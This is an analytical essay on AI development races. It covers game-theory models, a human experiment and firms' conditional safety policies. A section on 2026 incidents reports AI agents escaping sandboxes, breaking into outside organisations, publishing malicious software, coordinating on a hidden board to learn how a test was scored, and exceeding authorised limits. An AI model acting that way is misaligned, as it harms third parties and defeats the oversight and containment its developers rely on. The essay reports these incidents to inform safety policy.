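The payoff for second place also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the slower firm keeps earning profits, while Tan's second player gets nothing. In the example above, giving the second player 40% of the value would raise the point at which rivals rush to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, which is beyond the suicide region when D is 100. A penalty that falls only on the deploying player also matters, because it does not cancel out. As with the long and short races of Han and colleagues, which model fits better depends on whether the players expect the first superintelligence to settle everything.

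The papers also disagree about transparency. Fudenberg and Koh argue that seeing a rival's progress sooner helps sustain pacing. Tan expects it to help early in development but to be dangerous near the end, when a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants monitoring to come with an agreement to share the prize.

### The Saviour's Trap

Tan's argument becomes stronger if each player believes that it is the more careful one. He calls this the Saviour's Trap. Letting the rival deploy now increases the chance of disaster, so the two expected losses no longer cancel. The advantage of deploying first increases by

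D × (π_self − π_rival),

where π_self is the chance that the player's own system is aligned and π_rival is its estimate of the rival's chance. A larger D now makes the player hurry more. With the numbers above, if a player puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and D is 100, it will deploy first rather than second even if the system has no commercial value at all.

The players who are most worried about disaster are therefore the most eager to develop advanced AI first. Each may believe it is the safer developer, although they cannot both be right. Tan sees signs of this reasoning in how Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have justified competing at the frontier, since each has presented his company as a safer or more responsible alternative. His evidence is their public statements, which don't establish how much this belief affects their decisions compared with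 money or ambition.

Trust can still overcome the Saviour's Trap, but the player needs more of it. With V at 30 and D at 100, the player has to be 80% sure that its rival will wait, up from 70% when it thought the two were equally safe. With D at 1,000, it has to be 38% sure instead of 7%. However large D becomes, it has to be at least a third sure. If a developer believes its rivals are more careless than it is, greater danger cannot make it wait unless it also has some evidence that they will hold back.

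### When firms misjudge the danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard exactly. In practice, firms can only act on their estimates. With g at 0.2, firms that believe the hazard is 0.7 will race. If the true hazard is 1.7, they have about a 40% chance of disaster in the first three years, and racing is worth 24% less to them than pacing. If they had known the true hazard, they would have held back out of self-interest alone.

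Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect people to underestimate the danger. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Success in aligning a less advanced system could also make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always work. Competitors may disagree about each other's progress, since AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles.

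A warning that raises estimates of the danger would have different effects in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard moves firms towards pacing, unless they are already too far past the threshold. Tan expects a limited disaster to have little effect by itself, because a higher D still cancels out, though he expects it to speed up players who think they are safer than their rivals. He thinks it would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability.

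Disagreement between firms may be as serious as a shared mistake. Suppose two firms are level at the threshold with g at 0.2, and one believes the hazard is 1.7 while the other believes it is 0.7. The less worried firm races. The other is not the leader, so it can no longer reduce the danger by slowing down, and its best choice is to race too.

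## How much rivals speed up when safety is harder or easier

Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* settle into either racing or pacing. Real developers can also adjust by degrees, and if they speed up when safety work is going well, each advance in safety will lower the danger by less than it would at a constant speed. Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the size of this adjustment in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three competing AI labs.

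### Three labs in one takeoff

The race starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and gives the rest to customers. If all three labs choose 50%, the race lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months and extra research has diminishing returns, so halving the capability research share delays the finish by only about four months.

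Part of the danger comes from using a capable system, and it builds up for as long as the lab has that system. The rest comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would otherwise be. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs.

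A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together. Every lab that survives also keeps a business worth a third as much as the prize.

### What a month of delay has to buy

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later than planned. Its profits arrive a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If the prize is worth 3 and the surviving business is worth 1, the lab's expected total is 2, and the lower chance of winning reduces it by 0.05, or 2.5%. The lab will wait only if the delay raises its chance of survival by at least 2.75% in relative terms.

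Each of the three labs causes a third of the danger, so a month's delay by one lab can raise the chance of survival by 2.75% only if the same delay by all three would raise it by about 8.3%, for example from 25% to 27%. Racing labs stop slowing down once another month of delay would achieve less than that.

Gan compares this with a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest by setting the same research share for all of them. Because the labs wait together, no lab's chance of winning changes. They lose only 0.25% from a month's delay, so they accept it whenever it improves safety by more than that.

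| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize depends on speed, but each lab counts all the danger it causes | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

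Labs race this hard only because they both compete for the prize and ignore most of the danger they cause. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after labs already account for all the danger they cause closes only 39%.

The common rule amounts to a pause lasting years, in which the labs do almost no capability research while safety knowledge and computing power accumulate. By the end, 0.06% of their computing power is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what governments might accept, but it leaves a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

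### When safety research achieves more or less

The safety yield is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds, so a low yield is one way alignment can be hard. Gan varies the yield while keeping everything else the same.

| Safety yield (baseline = 1) | Risk if labs stayed at 50% research | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Research share under common rule | Risk under common rule |
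|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% (the limit) | 89.1% | 0.01% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 0.22% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 0.55% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% (the limit) | 44.0% | 1.96% | 3.5% |

When the yield rises by a quarter, the labs increase their research share and finish about a month sooner. The risk falls to 66%, but would have fallen to 63% without this speedup. Across the higher yields in the table, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so better safety research still makes everyone safer.

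Labs also race faster when safety research achieves less. When it yields three-quarters as much as in the baseline, they put everything except the fixed safety share into capability research, which adds 3 points to a risk that had already risen by 11.

Racing labs set their pace by how much danger a month of delay would remove. They learn little by waiting if safety research is unproductive, and little danger is left to remove if it is very productive. A month of delay is worth nearly the most to them at the baseline yield of safety research, so they speed up when the yield is much lower or much higher.

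Under the common rule, labs slow down as safety gets harder, from 1.96% research at the highest yield to 0.01% at the lowest. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule grows from about 41 points to 82. Within this one model, these results strongly support the argument that restraint weakens where it is most needed.

The pattern breaks down if safety research is much less productive still. At half the baseline yield, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share. If safety research achieves nothing, even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down, because delay would only mean more time exposed to dangerous systems. That conclusion assumes the labs are paid only when they finish. A lab that could stop at a safe level and support itself with revenue from customers would have another choice.

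Alignment could also be harder because the systems are more dangerous, while safety research stays as productive as before. By the same formulas, if the danger at every stage were 65% higher, racing at 50% research would carry a 90% risk. But the labs would cut their research share to about 11%, take about 28 months, and face a risk of about 71%. That is slightly below the baseline risk because each month of delay would remove more danger. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of harder alignment depends on whether it mainly makes restraint less useful or recklessness more dangerous.

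Requiring more safety work has a similar limitation. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs take computing power from customers and raise their research share to 75%. The requirement lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, while a common rule with the same safety spending would lower it to 4%. Gan uses this result to estimate how much the safety audits in September's White House accord could achieve.

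### Which numbers are assumptions

The racing results of 18 months and 75% risk are inputs to the model. Gan took both from an example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs spend 50% on research, and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that share. He set the safety yield so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, also a judgement from that example. The 8.3% follows from these choices and doesn't measure how any company behaves. The model adds a comparison with labs that coordinate or face different incentives.

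| Change to the assumptions | Risk when racing | Risk under common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Full speed carries a 25% risk | 25% | 4% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 10% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 4% |
| Prize is a quarter of the labs' total value, down from half | 49% | 6% |
| Prize rewards speed half as strongly | 49% | 6% |
| Prize rewards speed twice as strongly | 81% | 6% |

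In the 25% case, Gan reset the strength of the prize so that labs would still choose 50% research. The gap between racing and the common rule persists under every change, but its size varies widely, and small differences in how much speed matters produce very different races.

Under some assumptions, labs would not choose 50% research at any level of competition for the prize. This happens if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or if a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49%. AI researchers in surveys have put the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. If the risk in a takeoff were that low, labs would race harder than 50% even without a prize for speed, because they want their profits sooner and bear only a third of the risk.

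Several features of the model favour waiting. Half of the baseline safety learning needs no computing power, so knowledge accumulates during a pause almost regardless of effort. The danger is also over once the takeoff ends, and labs can't respond to each other as the race unfolds.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In Gan's model, faster racing cancels only part of a safety improvement. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft about races between countries, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that faster racing can increase risk by more than the improvement reduces it. They call this effect risk compensation.

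In one model, two countries compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The most capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. In the main example, losing to the rival is 30% as bad as a disaster, and each attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

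If the countries are level, both use the weaker version as long as the most capable one has more than about a 21% chance of causing a disaster. On these numbers, such a race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. If safety research then reduces the danger of the most capable version from 22% to 20%, both countries switch to it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 21%. Researchers would have to reduce that version's danger to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was before.

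The countries choose between distinct versions, so a small improvement can change their behaviour a lot. Gan's labs can adjust their research share by small amounts, so their response stays smaller than the improvement. AI companies make both kinds of decision. They can shift computing power gradually, but releasing a model or letting it act without supervision is closer to a yes-or-no choice.

Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals. If losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, both countries deploy the most capable version even when it carries a 30% risk of disaster, so making it safer only helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that when rivals are still avoiding a technology, researchers might sometimes wait to share small safety advances until they have larger ones.

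They also found that close races are not always the most dangerous. A country slightly behind a bitter rival may deploy whatever it has, but would be more careful if it caught up. When the rivals are less hostile, or the country behind has little chance of winning, that country waits, and the danger increases as it catches up.

### Cheaper computing power

Jensen and colleagues also used their model to examine how the falling price of computing power affects safety. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if the safety tax, θ, is below α/β, the ratio of how well safety scales with spending to how well performance does. In their main illustration that ratio is 1, which is also the value of θ above which doubling all spending increases the danger.

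Harder alignment (a higher θ) can therefore turn cheaper computing power from a benefit into a danger, even if no developer becomes less responsible. Gan's model has a similar imbalance, because growth in computing power speeds up capability research but not safety research.

Raising the price of compute for everyone would then help, but Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes price changes as not especially promising. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as a regulator wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can focus on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse, since rivals who are only slightly behind may cut safety to catch up.

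Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that extra resources can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner. But with few competitors, a firm may use them for more safety work as well as more capability work, so limits on computing power could increase the risk.

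### More rivals

In Gan's baseline, the race is faster when there are more labs. A racing lab would accept a month of delay only for a safety gain of at least 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. As the number of labs goes from two to three to four, the research share rises from 11% to 50% to the 95% limit, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, the firms race even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

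Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. He concluded that a single developer is safer than a race, but that two rivals can be the worst case, with further rivals making everyone more careful. In his model, a player that loosens its safety restrictions gets a stronger technology, and the danger depends only on the most reckless player. Anyone more careful than that player can loosen its restrictions without adding risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level.

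The two results are closer than they look. Gan also tries a version in which each lab's danger stays the same when others join. In that version and in Polborn's, the number of rivals, N, affects the reward for cutting corners through the same expression:

(N − 1)p / (N(N + p)),

where p is the value of the prize compared with the value of surviving without it. With few rivals, adding one gives each player someone else to beat. With many, a small advantage hardly changes anyone's chance of winning. The expression is highest when N is 1 + √(1 + p). If the prize is worth half as much as surviving without it, two rivals have the strongest incentive to cut corners. If it is worth three times as much, the worst number is three, and at fifteen times it is five.

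Total danger also depends on whether each new developer adds its own risk. Polborn assumes one unknown limit for everyone, as with the possibility that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A second developer that stays within the level the first has already reached then adds no risk. AI labs could each make their own mistakes in training, so each new lab probably adds some danger. When Gan models risk this way, total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five, even where individual labs slow down.

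### One lab holding back

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. With milder restraint, the share is only slightly larger. If one lab limits itself to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction achieved if all three did so, when the risk would fall to 52%.

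The rivals slow down because the restrained lab has nearly dropped out of the contest. Each of the other two now has only one serious rival, so finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.25% of its expected value instead of 2.5%. If the prize were smaller relative to the value of surviving, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up. The restrained lab would also gain by breaking its pledge, since another month of delay is worth far less to it than the 8.3% it would need to justify waiting.

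Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such commitments. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan also finds that rivals respond to restraint, but Gan's figures suggest the response could be much too small to replace a common rule.

Labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, because that research would advance every lab at once. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, which would bring back part of the incentive to race.

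Published findings would also reach developers abroad, where a domestic rule does not apply. In a companion paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country limits its own labs to 2.5% research while a foreign rival keeps racing. The chance of a global catastrophe is still 57%, and the foreign rival accounts for 33 percentage points of that.

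## How people and companies act when safety is costly and danger visible

In the race models, firms and labs always choose the option with the highest payoff, given the danger. Real people may underrate a danger or overreact to it, copy a rival without calculating anything, or hold back even when it costs them money. Whether visible danger restores restraint therefore depends partly on how people actually behave. The evidence so far comes from one experiment and from what AI companies did in 2026.

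### A race between strangers

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han had earlier helped build the model of speed and danger that contains a dilemma zone. The two researchers recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company competing with the other's to develop a technology.

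In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player's company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the final round. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which players shared if they tied.

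At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, so a player in the 90% group who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

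The payoffs give the following expected earnings for a nine-round race, the average length, if each player makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only the rival unsafe | Only this player unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development pays better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best to match the rival.

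Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024. They expected players to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups often chose unsafe development, and the average difference between the groups was negligible, at about 3% of a standard deviation.

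The researchers added the 10% group later, after players in the first two groups behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Players facing a 10% maximum risk chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but this looks like a mistake, because the effect sizes and regression results both show more unsafe play at the lowest risk. Players therefore responded when the danger rose from mild to severe, but not when it rose from severe to extreme.

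The payoffs may explain this. A player's best choice against a safe rival changes when the maximum risk of a setback rises from 10% to 60%, but not when it rises from 60% to 90%. Even with a 90% maximum, one unsafe round in a nine-round race adds only a 10% chance of a setback. If the rival stays safe throughout, that round also wins the whole prize, raising the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99.

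### What predicted unsafe play

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the data, so any patterns they found are more likely to be due to chance.

Players' strongest tendency was to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make somewhat more unsafe choices later. The maximum risk had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the history of the race.

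Copying looks weaker in the preregistered statistical model. In that model, the player's own last move was the best predictor, and people who had just been unsafe were less likely to be unsafe again. The association with the rival's last move was in the same direction as before but narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The model allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, which leaves less for the rival's last move to explain.

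The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is the least certain. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the researchers accounted for the player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, a larger lead tended to go with higher odds of unsafe development. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

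The game's rules may have encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A losing player could choose unsafe development, earn more in every round and face no danger unless they caught up. In reality, a company's system can cause a disaster whether or not the company wins the race.

The danger was also private, so a reckless player could never harm the rival. This should favour caution, because each player bore the whole risk of their own choices, whereas developers facing a shared catastrophe bear only part of the risk they create. But people who care about others might take fewer risks when the danger is shared, and the experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

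The experiment also cannot show what happens when safety becomes costlier. An unsafe choice was always half a step faster than a safe one, and everyone had a rival. The stakes were small sums of money, and 44% of the participants were from South Africa, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how chief executives behave. They do make it less plausible that severe danger is enough to make competitors cautious, because players who each faced up to a 90% chance of losing everything were not more cautious than those who faced 60%.

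Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players with four simple strategies. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was to always be unsafe. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start safe and then copy the rival. High risk therefore made it worthwhile to be safe when the rival was, but even the strategy that did best at 90% abandoned safety as soon as the rival did. The version of the simulation that best fitted the experiment needed so much random behaviour that the fit is only weak support for the model.

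### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, sets out the safeguards the company will have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not adequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

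OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones.

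These clauses resemble the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival. They protect a careful company from losing everything to a careless one, and they may discourage defection, since a developer that skips a safeguard can expect others to follow. But they let one careless company lower the standard for all, and none of the clauses becomes harder to use as the danger grows.

Companies also have to guess what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such uncertainty makes pacing harder to sustain. OpenAI promised to start publishing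 one measure of its progress, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs calculate it differently, so outsiders will struggle to compare the figures.

Anthropic would seldom meet its condition about having a lead. In an essay at the end of November, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A long lead makes it easier to wait in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but it can make waiting harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

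However, a company's written policy is a poor guide to what it does. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic therefore began its longest known delay of 2026 in February, the same month it weakened its pledge to pause.

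### Agents that broke out

The most visible danger of 2026 came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

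Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error during a training run to get limited internet access, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

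### What the companies stopped doing

Both companies slowed down, although no law required them to. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level of hacking ability.

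For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began giving the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its most powerful hacking abilities.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious controls to prevent incidents still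 seemed to be missing.

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and most other use of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after cutting the training systems off from the internet. Late that month, it confirmed how much it had learned from the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes a test in which OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI said none of the routes let agents get out easily while hiding their activity from its monitors.

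OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in mid-September while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can thus use its own voluntary delay to argue against slowing the whole industry.

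In its longest training delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement of the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company had raised its standards for alignment and for protecting its model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model, and did not yet meet them.

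Along with the delay, Anthropic gave up some capability work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic also decided not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training it. Smaller research runs continue during the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if security work had not progressed enough by January.

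Rivals kept releasing models throughout.

| Period in 2026 | What the company held back | How long | What rivals released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: Mythos | About 4 months | Meta's Muse Spark |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its newest models | 2 weeks | xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, just afterwards |
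| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and most use of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| From October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI's Astra, on more platforms |

Trade reports from the time date Muse Spark to April (Axios), Grok 4.6 to August (9to5Mac) and Gemini 4 Argon to September (9to5Google). Google limited access to Argon at first. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September escape. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's wider distribution of Astra in December.

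A company that pauses training can keep selling the models it has already built, as Fudenberg and Koh's paused firm does. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pretraining the next one. Customers therefore saw no gap, and the delay may show up only in 2027, if the next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

### Weeks are not years

These episodes count against the bleakest version of the argument. In Tan's model, a company that expects its rivals to go ahead should never wait, however great the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both waited while their rivals continued, and OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

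In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if this raises its chance of survival by 2.75%, so a six-week delay would need to raise it by about 4%. A lab that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would need the delay to bring it below 17%. Few people would claim that six weeks of security work by one company reduces the risk that much. Anthropic may therefore be more cautious than Gan's labs, or the delay may set it back much less than the calculation assumes, because smaller research runs continue and the final date may slip by less than six weeks.

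The companies also stopped for problems they could fix quickly. OpenAI's two training pauses added up to about 25 days, and it ended the second after repairing its containment systems, without having to solve alignment first. If a pause could end only when researchers knew how to align a much more capable system, nobody could say in advance how long it would last. The two countries in *AI 2040* delay superintelligence for ten years, nearly ninety times as long as Anthropic's six weeks.

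The harm from these incidents was also more like the setback in the experiment than a shared catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face damaged that company and OpenAI's reputation, while rivals lost nothing. OpenAI had a selfish reason to prevent another incident, since customers, courts and regulators could hold it responsible. Its caution afterwards is therefore weak evidence about what it would do to reduce a danger it shares with every rival, when most of that danger would remain if it stopped alone.

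Ongoing safeguards may delay developers as much as the pauses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If that applied to all of the company's computing, and computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the overhead would set OpenAI back by about seven weeks. The setback would be like Anthropic's delay, but permanent. OpenAI accepted the overhead after an incident, although no rule required its rivals to do the same.

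Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has suggested that it would stop for long on its own. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. No company has yet said it is in a situation where either statement would apply.

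A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this position with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when the careful company moves quickly and 60% when somebody else does, the careful company lowers the odds by stopping alone. This is a milder form of Tan's Saviour's Trap, in which a company that thinks itself safer than its rivals can slow down a little but never enough to lose its place. By this reasoning, delays have to stay short, and a harder alignment problem would not lengthen them unless rivals waited too.

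### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the November delay happened as the company describes it. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a fake pause would tempt an insider to expose it.

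Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the risk section of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. A major stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but they evidently did not treat six weeks as a serious loss.

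A company that holds back in a way its rivals can't verify can still reduce the danger from its own work, but it gives them little reason to hold back too. The reciprocity that Fernández Domingos and Han found in the experiment depends on players seeing each other's last move. An AI company sees a rival's product launches much more clearly than the rival's training schedule, so it is more likely to copy the rival's speed than its restraint.

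### Danger that people dispute or notice late

Visible danger can persuade people only if they agree about what they are seeing. The people who warn most often about advanced AI also sell it, which gives others a reason to discount their warnings. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development if the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think the proposal was genuine and believed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

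People who accept that an incident happened may still disagree about its cause. Anthropic's breaches took place during misconfigured tests, and OpenAI traced its September escape to a configuration error. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can reasonably say that engineers made mistakes and have now fixed them. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will notice that the systems took advantage of those mistakes, and that hundreds of agents cooperated in doing so in July. Both descriptions fit the facts, so an incident can leave estimates of the danger almost unchanged.

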